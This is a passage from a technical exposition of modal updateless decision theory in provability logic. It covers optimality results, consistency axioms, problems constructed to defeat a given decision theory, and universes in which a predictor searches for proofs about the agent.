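3. Extensionality is a theorem of GL, so P(A) ↔ P(χ(i\*)).
4. One conjunct of φ is P_j\*(χ(i\*)). With the third line, this gives P_j\*(A), which is U_j\*.

So PA + φ proves A_i\* → U_j\*, and the search for this implication succeeds if the agent reaches it. The third line requires *provable* extensionality. The derivation does not assume that φ is true or depend on which action the agent actually takes.

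**If the agent stops early, it still gets the outcome in the proof it found.** Suppose the agent stops at a proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ for some pair that comes before rank j\* and action i\*. It then takes action i, so Aᵢ is true. Since φ is true and PA proves only truths, the implication is also true, and the agent gets rank j.

If j is better than j\*, the agent has done better than any agent can, which is a contradiction. If j equals j\*, then i is less than i\*. By extensionality the agent's rank is f(i), and since exactly one rank occurs, f(i) = j\*. This contradicts the choice of i\* as the lowest-numbered best action. The agent therefore does not stop early. It takes action i\* and gets rank j\*.

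Proving optimality does not strictly require the second case, because an agent that stopped early at rank j\* would still get the best outcome. The second case only identifies which of several equally good actions the agent takes.

The last part of the proof also shows why spurious proofs are harmless, although PA + φ may prove many false-looking implications about actions the agent does not take. Consider P₁(a) = a₁ and P₂(a) = a₂. The first search finds the tautology A₁ → A₁, and PA can verify that it does, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore also proves A₂ → U₁, that action 2 would lead to the best outcome, because the agent does not take action 2. This spurious proof is harmless because the agent has already stopped searching. If the search had reached it first, the agent would have taken action 2, and the implication would have been about the action taken. The first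 implication the agent finds is always about the action it takes, so with sound axioms the agent gets the outcome it has proved.

### Which assumption each step needs

| Assumption | Step that uses it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one outcome occurs | f assigns one rank to each action | An action has two ranks, or none |
| The problem is extensional | No agent does better than the best constant agent | The agent matches the best constant agent but not the best agent |
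| Extensionality is provable | The agent derives its own payoff from that of a constant agent | The agent can prove the whole payoff table and still choose badly |
| φ implies the payoff of the best action | The same derivation, last line | The search for the best action fails |
| φ is sound | Earlier proofs must be true | The agent stops on a proof of something false |

The lenient predictor in Newcomb's problem illustrates the second row. The better of the two constant agents earns 1,000,000, but an agent that two-boxes, but not provably, earns 1,001,000.

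For the third row we need a problem that is extensional in arithmetic but not provably so. Let

P₁(a) = a₂ ∧ (¬□□⊥ ∨ □a₂) and P₂(a) = ¬P₁(a).

Action 2 earns the best outcome, provided that if PA proves its own inconsistency, PA also proves that the agent takes action 2. PA does not prove its own inconsistency, so this condition always holds in arithmetic, and P₁(a) has the same truth value as a₂ for every agent. PA can also prove the payoff table, because P₁ reduces to ⊤ for the agent that always takes action 2 and to ⊥ for the agent that always takes action 1. So φ is a tautology, and the agent reasons in plain PA.

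| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search to succeed | A₁ → U₁ | A₂ → U₁ | A₁ → U₂ |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank obtained | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At level 1 the agent takes action 2, but □□⊥ is still true there, so the best outcome also requires □A₂. Because the agent took action 1 at level 0, □A₂ is false and the agent gets the outcome of rank 2. At every higher level, the implication A₂ → U₁ then has a counterexample at a lower level, so the agent cannot prove it. The agent settles on action 1 and misses the best outcome, although PA proves both entries of the payoff table.

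Adding ¬□□⊥ as an axiom solves this particular problem, because PA + ¬□□⊥ proves that P₁(a) is equivalent to a₂. The search for A₂ → U₁ then succeeds and the agent takes action 2. So an optimal version of UDT can exist even where extensionality is not a theorem of GL. But the axiom then has to supply the connection between the agent and the constant agents, which the payoff map alone does not contain.

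Soundness matters in the other half of the proof. In Newcomb's problem with two-boxing as action 1, the agent that reasoned in PA + ⊥ could prove that one-boxing pays the million, as the proof requires. It two-boxed because it could also prove that two-boxing pays the million, and it searched for that proof first.

Consistency of the axioms is not enough either. The theory PA + □⊥ is consistent, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥, but its added axiom, that PA is inconsistent, is false. In the problem that depends on the consistency of PA, an agent with this axiom cannot prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome. It can prove this of action 2, using the false axiom, so it takes action 2 and gets rank 2. The same axiom does no harm when P₁(a) is simply a₂, where the agent still takes action 2. With an unsound φ, success depends on whether the false axiom bears on the payoffs.

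### Doing at least as well as another theory

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms determine the outcome of the best action. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a version that compares UDT with one other decision theory at a time, and Fallenstein worked out the proof. Let T be any modal decision theory and P a provably extensional problem. Suppose that φ is sound and that PA + φ proves that T takes action k on P and gets rank r. Then modal UDT with the axiom φ gets rank r or better on P.

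Write B for the formulas for T's action. The proof applies extensionality twice inside PA + φ:

1. T takes action k, so B ↔ χ(k), and extensionality gives P(B) ↔ P(χ(k)). Since T gets rank r, the constant agent χ(k) gets rank r too.
2. Suppose that UDT takes action k. Then A ↔ χ(k), and extensionality gives P(A) ↔ P(χ(k)). So UDT gets rank r.

PA + φ therefore proves A_k → U_r. UDT stops at this proof or an earlier one, and no earlier proof is for a worse rank. By soundness, UDT gets the rank in the proof where it stops, so it gets rank r or better.

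Both facts about the rival are necessary. The problem that depends on the consistency of PA shows why. Modal UDT in plain PA gets rank 2 there, and two very simple rivals get rank 1:

| Rival | Does PA prove its action? | Does PA prove its rank? | Rank obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| Takes action 1 if PA is consistent, otherwise action 2 | no | yes | 1 |

The first rival takes action 1 by definition, but it gets rank 1 only because PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. The second rival gets rank 1 whether or not PA is consistent, since it switches its action exactly when the problem switches the rewarded action. PA proves that this rival wins, but this doesn't help UDT, which must choose a specific action, because PA does not prove which action wins. With the axiom ¬□⊥, both columns become "yes" for both rivals, and UDT gets rank 1.

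The optimality theorem follows from the comparison theorem if we take the rival to be the constant agent that takes the best action i\*. PA proves which action the rival takes, so φ need only imply the outcome it gets, which is the single formula P_j\*(χ(i\*)). The proof-searching agent's axioms don't have to determine the payoffs of the other actions. If they don't, its searches for proofs about those actions may fail or may prove something true, and neither prevents the best outcome.

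The comparison theorem implies that, on a provably extensional problem, another theory can beat UDT only if UDT's axioms fail to prove that theory's action or its result. This exception seems reasonable. An agent with ten years to calculate cannot be expected to match one with eleven on a question that takes eleven years to answer, and a limit on what UDT's axioms can prove is like a limit on calculation time.

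### Consistency axioms suffice

The proof constructs a new φ for each problem from the problem's own formulas. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that this is unnecessary, because a consistency axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ with a large enough n decides the whole payoff table.

The reason is that every closed formula is equivalent in GL to a combination, by ordinary connectives, of formulas of the form □ⁱ⊥. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, presents this theorem as one of the oldest results in provability logic. Since the ordinary connectives cause no difficulty, Boolos reduces the proof to finding such a combination for □C when C is already one.

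The levels at which C is true determine the combination. If C is true at every level, □C is equivalent to ⊤. Otherwise, let k be the lowest level at which C is false. Then □C is true at levels 0 to k and false above k. The formula □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ is true at exactly the same levels, so the two are equivalent. For example, ¬□⊥ is false at level 0, so k = 0 and □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥.

Suppose n is at least as large as every i in the combination for some closed formula. PA proves □ⁱ⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ whenever i is at most n, so PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ refutes every □ⁱ⊥ in the combination. Replacing each of them by ⊥ leaves a formula built only from ⊤ and ⊥, whose truth value can be calculated. PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ therefore proves either the closed formula or its negation. Because PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ is sound, it proves whichever of them is true.

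The payoff map φ is a conjunction of finitely many true closed formulas, so PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves φ for every sufficiently large n. For any such n, both halves of the optimality proof hold with ¬□ⁿ⊥ as the agent's axiom, because the derivation about action i\* needs only that the axiom imply φ, and the argument about earlier searches needs only that the axiom be sound. Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for a version of modal UDT with the chicken rule.

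It is enough to choose n equal to the maximum nesting depth of boxes in the problem, because the truth value of a closed formula with boxes nested at most d deep is constant from level d on. This is obvious for d = 0, where there are no boxes. For □C with C nested at most d − 1 deep, the value of C is constant from level d − 1 on. The levels below d therefore include every level at which C can still vary and at least one at which it has settled, so □C has the same value at every level from d on. If the problem contains no boxes, n = 0 and PA suffices.

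The simplification relies on the limited vocabulary of GL. The argument does not carry over in general to interpretability logic (IL), which adds a connective for the claim that one theory can interpret another. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) reports that many closed formulas of IL, but not all, have equivalents in GL. Full arithmetic causes a similar difficulty. Even with the axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ for all n, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem still applies, so some arithmetical sentence remains undecided. If a universe program rewards action 1 when that sentence is true and action 2 when it is false, no choice of n lets the agent prove which action is better. An axiom that directly stated the payoff map would still work, since the construction of φ requires only that the map have a true description.

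### How the required strength varies

No value of n is large enough for every problem. To see this, let the outcome depend on □ᵏ⊥ for some k of at least 1:

P₁(a) = (a₁ ∧ ¬□ᵏ⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □ᵏ⊥) and P₂(a) = ¬P₁(a).

In arithmetic □ᵏ⊥ is false, so action 1 is best. All the variables are outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional, and the axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥ suffices. With the next weaker axiom, ¬□ᵏ⁻¹⊥, the agent fails because its proofs must still hold at level k − 1, the last level at which action 2 is best. At that level the agent takes action 1 and gets rank 2, which rules out a proof of A₁ → U₁. For any n, setting k = n + 1 gives a problem on which the agent with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ does badly.

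A stronger axiom can make the result worse if it is still below the sufficient strength. The table below gives the agent's action at each level for k = 2. In this case, the problem rewards action 2 at levels 0 and 1, and action 1 from level 2 on.

| Agent reasons in | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and up | Rank in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
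| PA + ¬□⊥ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PA + ¬□□⊥ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent in plain PA gets the best outcome by luck. Over the first four levels, it gets each of the two ranks with each of the two actions, so from level 4 on it can prove nothing about what either action leads to. All four searches fail, and it takes the default action, action 1, which is the best one.

The agent with the axiom ¬□⊥ disregards level 0. Among the remaining levels below 4, it takes action 2 at only one, where it gets rank 2. At level 4 it can therefore prove A₂ → U₂, that action 2 leads to the second-best outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to a better outcome, so it takes action 2 and gets the second-best outcome. The extra axiom is true and the proof is correct, but the agent would have done better without a proof. It proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome only when it has the axiom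 ¬□□⊥.

This does not contradict the comparison theorem. PA + ¬□⊥ does not prove that the agent in plain PA takes action 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the stronger agent will match it.

An agent that strengthens its axioms as it goes might avoid the need to choose n in advance. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* examines such an agent, called "escalating modal UDT". For any theory X, let X+1 be X plus the axiom that X is consistent. Starting from PA, this yields PA+1, PA+2 and so on, and PA+n has the same theorems as PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥. The agent's k-th search uses PA+k. A later search can then prove that the earlier ones failed, which ordinary modal UDT often cannot do because it lacks the necessary consistency assumptions.

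The dependence on the problem remains even with escalation. With m actions and n ranks, the agent makes at most mn searches, so it never uses a theory stronger than PA+mn, but the boxes in a problem may be nested to any depth. The escalating agent may also fail to do well when the universe itself contains a proof search. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a problem whose outcome depends on the agent's action and on what PA+k proves about that action, where k exceeds the number of searches the agent makes. An agent that always takes one fixed action does better on this problem than escalating modal UDT.

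## Extensional problems built to defeat a given theory

The optimality theorem lets us choose UDT's axiom after we have seen the problem. If we have to fix the theory first, someone can design a problem to defeat it. The forum user drnickbone argued in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) that a theory can do worse than its rivals on such problems even when they are fair. The argument is mainly against timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, but it also applies to related theories such as UDT.

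One of its examples is a variant of Newcomb's problem. Omega, a truthful predictor, announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put 1,000,000 in the second box if the simulated agent one-boxed, and nothing if it two-boxed. The first box holds 1,000 as usual. A TDT agent can prove that it will choose as the simulated agent did, so it one-boxes and receives 1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes and receive 1,001,000.

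Omega never examines the agent in front of it, unlike Yudkowsky's predictor that hates the followers of some theory. The boxes have the same contents for everyone, so the problem is extensional.

### The construction in provability logic

Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. For any theory T with at least two actions and two ranks of outcome, there is a provably extensional problem on which T gets the second-best outcome and a very simple agent gets the best. These problems, called "evil" in the literature, compare the agent's action with the action T takes on the same problem. The agent gets rank 2 (second-best) if the actions match and rank 1 (best) if they differ.

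This looks circular, since T's action depends on the problem and the problem depends on T's action. The fixed-point theorem resolves the circle. Let a stand for the actual agent's action and b for T's, and define

F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b) and F₂(a, b) = a ↔ b,

with Fⱼ(a, b) = ⊥ for any further ranks. The construction then has three steps:

1. Find closed formulas B = B₁, …, Bₘ for which GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for every action i. They exist because T's variables occur only inside boxes.
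2. Define the problem as P(a) = F(a, B).
3. Since P(B) is F(B, B), GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(B)). This is the equation for T's action on P, and its solution is unique, so B is what T does on P.

T therefore matches B and gets rank 2. If T takes action i, any constant agent χ(k) with k ≠ i gets rank 1.

The problem is provably extensional even though its definition mentions T. T enters only through B, and the formulas in B have no variables. They may contain many boxes, but their truth values don't depend on which agent faces the problem. The variables a₁, …, aₘ all occur outside boxes, which is enough for provable extensionality. In the normal form, the entry P₁(χ(i)) of the payoff table is ¬Bᵢ. The same action, the one T takes, has the worse payoff for every agent. The game against Fiona, which Yudkowsky and Soares considered intuitively unfair, has the same structure.

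Whatever B is, F₁(B, B) is a contradiction and F₂(B, B) is a tautology, so by the substitution rule we can replace them with ⊥ and ⊤ inside T's boxes. B is therefore what T does in a universe that always returns the second-best outcome.

### Modal UDT against its own problem

Take two actions and two ranks, and let T be modal UDT in plain PA. On its own evil problem, U₁ is equivalent to ⊥ and U₂ to ⊤. A proof of Aᵢ → U₁ is then just a proof that the agent does not take action i, and the search procedure becomes:

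1. If PA proves ¬A₁, take action 1.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves ¬A₂, take action 2.
3. Otherwise, take action 1, because A₁ → ⊤ is trivially provable.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search to succeed | A₁ → U₁ | A₂ → U₁ | A₁ → U₂ |
| UDT's action, which is B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank that UDT obtains | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Action that earns rank 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At level 0 every search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1. This refutes ¬A₁ for all higher levels. At level 1 nothing has refuted ¬A₂, so the agent takes action 2. From level 2 on, both statements have counterexamples at lower levels, and the third step has the agent take action 1 again. In arithmetic, UDT takes action 1, although action 2 would give the best outcome.

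To find this out, UDT would need a proof that UDT takes action 1, but PA cannot prove this. If PA proved A₁, it would also prove ¬A₂, and the second step would make the agent take action 2, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The searches for the best outcome again act as a chicken rule. The same argument applies to UDT with any sound extra axiom on its own evil problem.

An agent with different axioms can prove that UDT in PA takes action 1. The next table covers other agents facing the same problem, where B is still the action of UDT in plain PA.

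| Agent in the slot | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up | Rank in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT in PA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| UDT in PA + ¬□⊥ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| UDT in PA + ¬□□⊥ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always takes action 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The agent with the axiom ¬□□⊥ ignores levels 0 and 1. Up to level 2 it has nothing to check, so its first search succeeds and it takes action 1. At level 2 this gives only the outcome of rank 2, so from level 3 on the search for a proof of A₁ → U₁ fails. The agent then proves A₂ → U₁, takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. B₁ is true at every level from 2 up, so PA + ¬□□⊥ proves the whole payoff map, and the optimality theorem guarantees this result.

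The weaker axiom ¬□⊥ is also enough, though the theorem does not guarantee it. The agent with this axiom takes level 1 into account, and B₁ is false there, so the agent cannot prove the payoff map. It can still prove A₂ → U₁, because it does not take action 2 at level 1.

### An axiom for every problem, but none for all of them

The evil problems seem to contradict the optimality theorem. The two results are compatible because their quantifiers come in a different order:

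- For every provably extensional problem P, there is a sound φ such that UDT with φ is optimal on P. (True.)
- There is a sound φ such that UDT with φ is optimal on every provably extensional problem P. (False.)

When we strengthen the axiom for a given P, we change the agent that faces P, but the formulas B inside P still describe the old agent. The new agent can prove what the old one does and take the other action. But it has its own evil problem, on which it fails in the same way. On that problem, UDT with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ takes action 1 at levels 0 to n, action 2 at level n + 1, and action 1 from level n + 2 on. For every n, it therefore takes action 1 in arithmetic, although action 2 would have been better.

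All these problems have the same true payoff map: action 1 leads to rank 2 and action 2 to rank 1. They differ only in how strong a theory must be to prove this. An agent that always takes action 2 wins on all of them without proving anything. (Its own evil problem rewards action 1.)

The discussion under *Problematic Problems for TDT* reached a similar conclusion informally. Commenters proposed a variant of TDT whose source code differs from the simulated agent's only in a comment. The variant notices the difference, infers that it is not the simulated agent, and takes both boxes. drnickbone replied that each variant has its own problematic problem, in which Omega simulates that variant. Another commenter compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. One can always add the right answer to a theory's "Gödel problem", but the enlarged theory has a new Gödel problem.

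The comparison also shows that the construction needs a problem that can describe the theory it is meant to defeat. One version of UDT searches for proofs in PA together with ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n. These axioms are sound and decide every closed modal formula, so this agent is optimal on every provably extensional problem in Fallenstein's language. It is not a modal agent, because no single modal formula expresses provability from these infinitely many axioms. Full arithmetic can still express the agent's evil problem, and the agent fails on it. A commenter made the corresponding point about programs, noting that if the agent had a halting oracle and Omega did not, Omega could not simulate the agent.

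### Losing to a rival and losing money

drnickbone's simulation problem is less general than the evil problems, because a theory can avoid being beaten on it by two-boxing. *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) examines this way out under the name "anti-Newcomb problem". Let XDT be the correct decision theory, whatever it is, and let Omega fill the second box only if a simulated XDT agent one-boxes. The post takes the position of a programmer who is deciding what kind of agent to build. If XDT two-boxes, the second box is empty whichever agent the programmer builds, so there is no reason to build one that one-boxes. The post concludes that XDT should two-box and leave with 1,000.

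A commenter objected that an XDT agent determines what the simulated agent does and could have had 1,000,000. But if XDT two-boxes, it is optimal by the definition used so far, because no agent can get more than 1,000 on the resulting problem. If XDT one-boxes, it gets 1,000,000 but is not optimal, because other agents get 1,001,000. This happens because the definition compares different agents on the same problem, whereas changing XDT's recommendation changes the problem.

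Other problems defeat a theory whichever choice it permits. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes one in which the agent may take either a transparent box that holds 1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. If XDT, now an arbitrary theory, permits taking the opaque box, that box is empty. Otherwise it holds 2,000.

| Problem built around a theory | The theory's choice | Its payoff | Best payoff for any agent |
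|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation problem | one-box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Simulation problem | two-box | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Skalse's problem | transparent box | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Skalse's problem | opaque box | 0 | 1,000 |
| Evil problem | any action | rank 2 | rank 1 |

Skalse's version also covers theories that permit more than one action, which Fallenstein's definitions exclude. If XDT permits taking either box, the opaque box is empty, and an agent that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT and better than some. If the theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the rule for filling the box can refer to that prior.

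Some familiar objections to Newcomb's problem do not apply to Skalse's problem. A defender of CDT can say that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor gave them better options, but in Skalse's problem everyone has the same options with the same consequences. Skalse's problem also does not require anyone to predict the agent. It only requires computing what XDT recommends, which must be possible if agents can use XDT at all.

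Skalse takes seriously the reply that followers of different theories do not face the same problem. Someone who follows XDT, and knows it, can infer from their own choice what the opaque box contains. Someone who follows another theory cannot make that inference, so the two assign different probabilities to the contents given each action. Skalse distinguishes three kinds of equivalence. Two decision situations are physically equivalent if the same actions have the same consequences, experientially equivalent if the agents make the same observations, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, no theory has outperformed XDT on the same problem.

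This reply would also prevent us from comparing CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem, because followers of the two theories who know their own theory are in different epistemic states there. Fallenstein's definitions are closer to the physical sense, since they identify a problem with its formulas. UDT in PA and UDT in PA + ¬□□⊥ therefore face the same problem, although they can prove different things about it.

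Skalse also considers the view that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box even though others earn more. XDT's followers get 1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. But a follower of another theory who takes the opaque box and finds 2,000 has hardly made a mistake. The rational choice would then depend on which theory one already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the two agents face different problems.

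### Randomizing, and being told the answer

Christiano replied to Fallenstein's construction by suggesting that an optimal theory might still exist if the agent can randomize and the universe cannot observe its random bits. This works when there are two actions. Suppose the problem runs T with fresh random bits and gives the worse outcome to agents whose action matches T's output. If T tosses a fair coin, every agent matches with probability one half, so T does as well as any other agent.

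The other example in *Problematic Problems for TDT* avoids this by making the prize's location depend on the agent's probabilities. Omega presents ten boxes and lets the agent take one. It has put 1,000,000 in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The smallest of ten probabilities is at most 10%, so a TDT agent wins with probability at most 10%. It reaches 10% by choosing uniformly, which puts the prize in box 1. Any other agent can follow the same reasoning, take box 1 and win for certain. With N boxes, a TDT agent's chance is at most 1/N. A commenter pointed out that the same design works against any theory.

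Christiano did not accept this as a counterexample to the standard he had in mind. The competitor wins by thinking strictly longer than UDT: it first works out what UDT does and then responds. He proposed giving UDT the competitor's output and requiring only that UDT then do at least as well as the competitor on any extensional problem. The ten-box problem does not defeat this weaker standard. If UDT is told that the competitor takes box 1, it can take box 1 too and win, since Omega simulated an agent that had not been told.

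Christiano then asked whether some other set-up would violate the standard, and whether it would need the sudden jump in the ten-box problem, where a tiny change in the probabilities can move the prize to another box. He answered with a version of Newcomb's problem. The competitor is a CDT agent that two-boxes. The probability that the second box is full equals the probability p that a UDT agent one-boxes *after being told that the CDT agent two-boxes*. The expected payoffs are

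UDT: 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), and CDT: 1,000,000p + 1,000.

The CDT agent gets 1,000p more than UDT. UDT could match it by copying it, but then p = 0 and both get 1,000. UDT maximizes its own payoff at p = 1, where it gets 1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets 1,001,000. The payoffs vary continuously with p, so the jump is not essential. One can adapt the ten-box problem in the same way by having Omega simulate a UDT agent that knows the competitor will take box 1. If UDT copies the competitor, the prize moves to box 2 and neither wins. If UDT chooses uniformly at random, it wins with probability 10% and the competitor wins for certain.

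So the standard fails if UDT learns only the competitor's action. The theorem in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* avoids these cases because it also requires a proof of the competitor's outcome. In the modal version of Christiano's example, PA trivially proves that a constant two-boxer two-boxes, but it does not prove that the second box is full. If it did, UDT would prove that two-boxing yields 1,001,000, so it would two-box and the box would be empty.

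## Problems that predict the agent by reasoning about it

An evil problem refers to a particular theory, but it still runs the agent it is given, and the outcome depends on that agent's action. The optimality theorem covers only universes that depend on the action in this way. If the universe instead searches for proofs about the agent, the agent's action appears inside a box (the provability operator), and extensionality usually fails. Patrick LaVictoire showed, using an example he worked out with Marcello Herreshoff, that the theorem then fails on very simple problems.

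LaVictoire regarded extensional problems as the ones that really have only one player. In these problems, the agent depends on the universe only by proving things about it, and the universe depends on the agent only by running it. If the universe also proves things about the agent, the problem is closer to a game between two reasoners.

### Two universes that defeat every modal theory

The example has two actions, a and not-a, and two outcomes, good and bad. Let A mean that the agent takes a. The two universes are:

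- First universe: the outcome is good if and only if □A.
- Second universe: the outcome is good if and only if □¬A.

An agent that always takes a wins the first universe, and one that always takes not-a wins the second, but no modal decision theory wins both.

□X is true in arithmetic exactly when X is true at every level. A theory therefore wins the first universe only if it takes a at every level, and the second only if it takes not-a at every level. At level 0 every boxed formula is true. All the variables in a theory's formulas are inside boxes, so its action at level 0 is the same in every universe. The theory loses in the second universe if that action is a, and in the first if it is not-a.

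LaVictoire's own proof uses the second incompleteness theorem. Let X mean that the theory takes a in the first universe, and Y that it takes not-a in the second.

1. If PA is inconsistent, every boxed formula is true and the theory acts alike in both universes. GL proves this, so it proves (X ∧ Y) → ¬□⊥.
2. If the theory won both universes, □X and □Y would be true. Then □(X ∧ Y) would be true, and by the first step so would □¬□⊥.
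3. PA would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.

The result depends on the rule that a theory can get information about its universe only through provability. A lookup table, which is not a modal theory, would win in both universes. It would compare the text of the universe with two stored texts and return a for one and not-a for the other. This works because PA can verify a comparison of texts.

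Evil problems are a weaker obstacle than LaVictoire's two problems, since a theory with a stronger axiom can win each evil problem. For any finite list of provably extensional problems, modal UDT with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is optimal on the whole list if n is large enough. But no modal theory is optimal on both of LaVictoire's problems, neither of which refers to any theory.

### Why no extra axiom helps

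Even choosing a new axiom for each problem, as the optimality theorem allows, does not help in the second universe. Let a be action 1 and not-a be action 2, so that U₁, the good outcome, is □A₂. Modal UDT in plain PA behaves as follows:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search to succeed | A₁ → U₁ | A₁ → U₁ | A₂ → U₁ | A₂ → U₂ |
| Action | a | a | not-a | not-a |
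| Outcome | good | bad | bad | bad |

At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so every search succeeds and the agent takes a. The outcome is good because □A₂ is true. At level 1 nothing has refuted A₁ → U₁, so the agent takes a again. But the agent did not take not-a at level 0, so □A₂ is now false and the outcome is bad. At level 2 the agent turns to A₂ → U₁, which nothing has refuted because the agent has never taken not-a. It takes not-a, and the outcome is still bad. From then on it can prove only that not-a leads to the bad outcome.

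In arithmetic, then, the agent takes not-a, just like the constant agent that wins, but it gets the bad outcome because PA does not prove that it takes not-a.

The optimality proof prescribes an axiom that states the true payoff of each constant agent. Here the axiom reduces to ¬□⊥. The constant not-a agent gets the good outcome because □⊤ is true, and the constant a agent gets the bad outcome because □⊥ is false. The next table shows the results of adding each of two axioms, this one and a stronger one.

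| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and up | Outcome in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT in PA | a | a | not-a | not-a | not-a | bad |
| UDT in PA + ¬□⊥ | a | a | not-a | a | a | bad |
| UDT in PA + ¬□□⊥ | a | a | a | not-a | a | bad |
| Always takes not-a | not-a | not-a | not-a | not-a | not-a | good |

The added axioms change the action but not the outcome. With ¬□⊥ added, the agent can prove that its outcome is bad whatever it does, so it takes the lower-numbered action.

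The same failure occurs for every φ. The agent first checks whether □(φ → (A₁ → U₁)) is true, and at level 0 it is true regardless of φ. Modal UDT therefore always takes its first action at level 0. In this universe that action is a, so □¬A is false at every higher level. The argument doesn't require φ to be sound, so false axioms don't prevent the failure either.

If we number not-a first, UDT takes not-a at every level and wins the second universe. It then loses the first, by the same argument with the actions exchanged. The numbering mattered only for ties in the optimality proof, but here it determines which universe UDT loses.

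The optimality proof fails at the step where the agent tries to derive its own payoff from that of a constant agent. Taking the same action is no longer enough, because the agent must also know that PA *proves* that the two act alike. This is a fact about the agent's own reasoning, and it does not follow from the assumption that the agent takes not-a.

### Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor

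The strict predictor in Newcomb's problem, which fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, causes the same trouble. There are now four ranks: 1,001,000 for two-boxing with a full box, 1,000,000 for one-boxing with a full box, 1,000 for two-boxing with an empty box, and 0 for one-boxing with an empty box. With one-boxing as action 1, modal UDT in plain PA goes through these stages:

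| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | one-box | two-box | two-box | one-box |
| Second box | full | full | empty | empty |
| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The agent ends with the worst possible payoff, whereas an agent that always one-boxes gets 1,000,000. Over the first four levels, each action leads to two different payoffs, so from level 4 on the agent cannot prove anything about the payoff of either action. It falls back on the default, one-boxing, but its two-boxing at levels 1 and 2 has already ruled out a proof that it one-boxes. Adding the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ only delays this sequence by n levels.

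With the lenient predictor, which fills the box unless PA proves that the agent two-boxes, UDT obtains the highest payoff:

| Predictor | One-boxing numbered first | Two-boxing numbered first |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Strict proof search | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient proof search | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |

In the last row UDT two-boxes, but PA can't prove this, because the agent one-boxes at some low level. So UDT can do very well outside the extensional class, but it has no guarantee of doing so. Whether it wins or loses depends on what the predictor does when it finds no proof. LaVictoire was uneasy about the name "modal UDT" because the algorithm does not do here what the philosophical idea behind UDT suggests it should.

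### Predictors with stronger axioms

A predictor with stronger axioms can prove more about the agent, which might remove the difficulty. A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers the two universes with PA+100 in place of PA. LaVictoire's argument no longer applies as it stands, because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. The commenter concluded that an agent can win both universes by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter also considered N actions, with a universe for each action that rewards it if PA+M proves the agent takes it, and conjectured that some theory wins all N universes exactly when M ≥ N − 1.

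Evaluating the two universes level by level gives a different answer, at least for modal theories in Fallenstein's sense. PA+M excludes all levels below M, so a theory wins only if it takes the rewarded action at every level from M up. The predictor has nothing to check at levels 0 to M, and the outcome there is good in both universes. A theory's action at level M depends only on the outcomes at lower levels, so for every M, it takes the same action at level M in both universes and loses in one of them. In the second universe, the commenter's kind of agent takes a up to level M + 1 and not-a from there on. It ends up with the right action, but PA+M cannot prove this.

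The main text of the post reports a similar gap for escalating modal UDT, whose k-th search uses PA+k. LaVictoire had conjectured that if the predictor's theory is stronger than any that the agent uses, then in simple problems the predictor is right about the agent, and the agent takes the best action given that the predictor is right. The post refutes both halves with programs of this shape, where K is larger than the number of searches that the agent makes:

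```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if proves(PA+K, "A() = 2") else 0
    return 5
```

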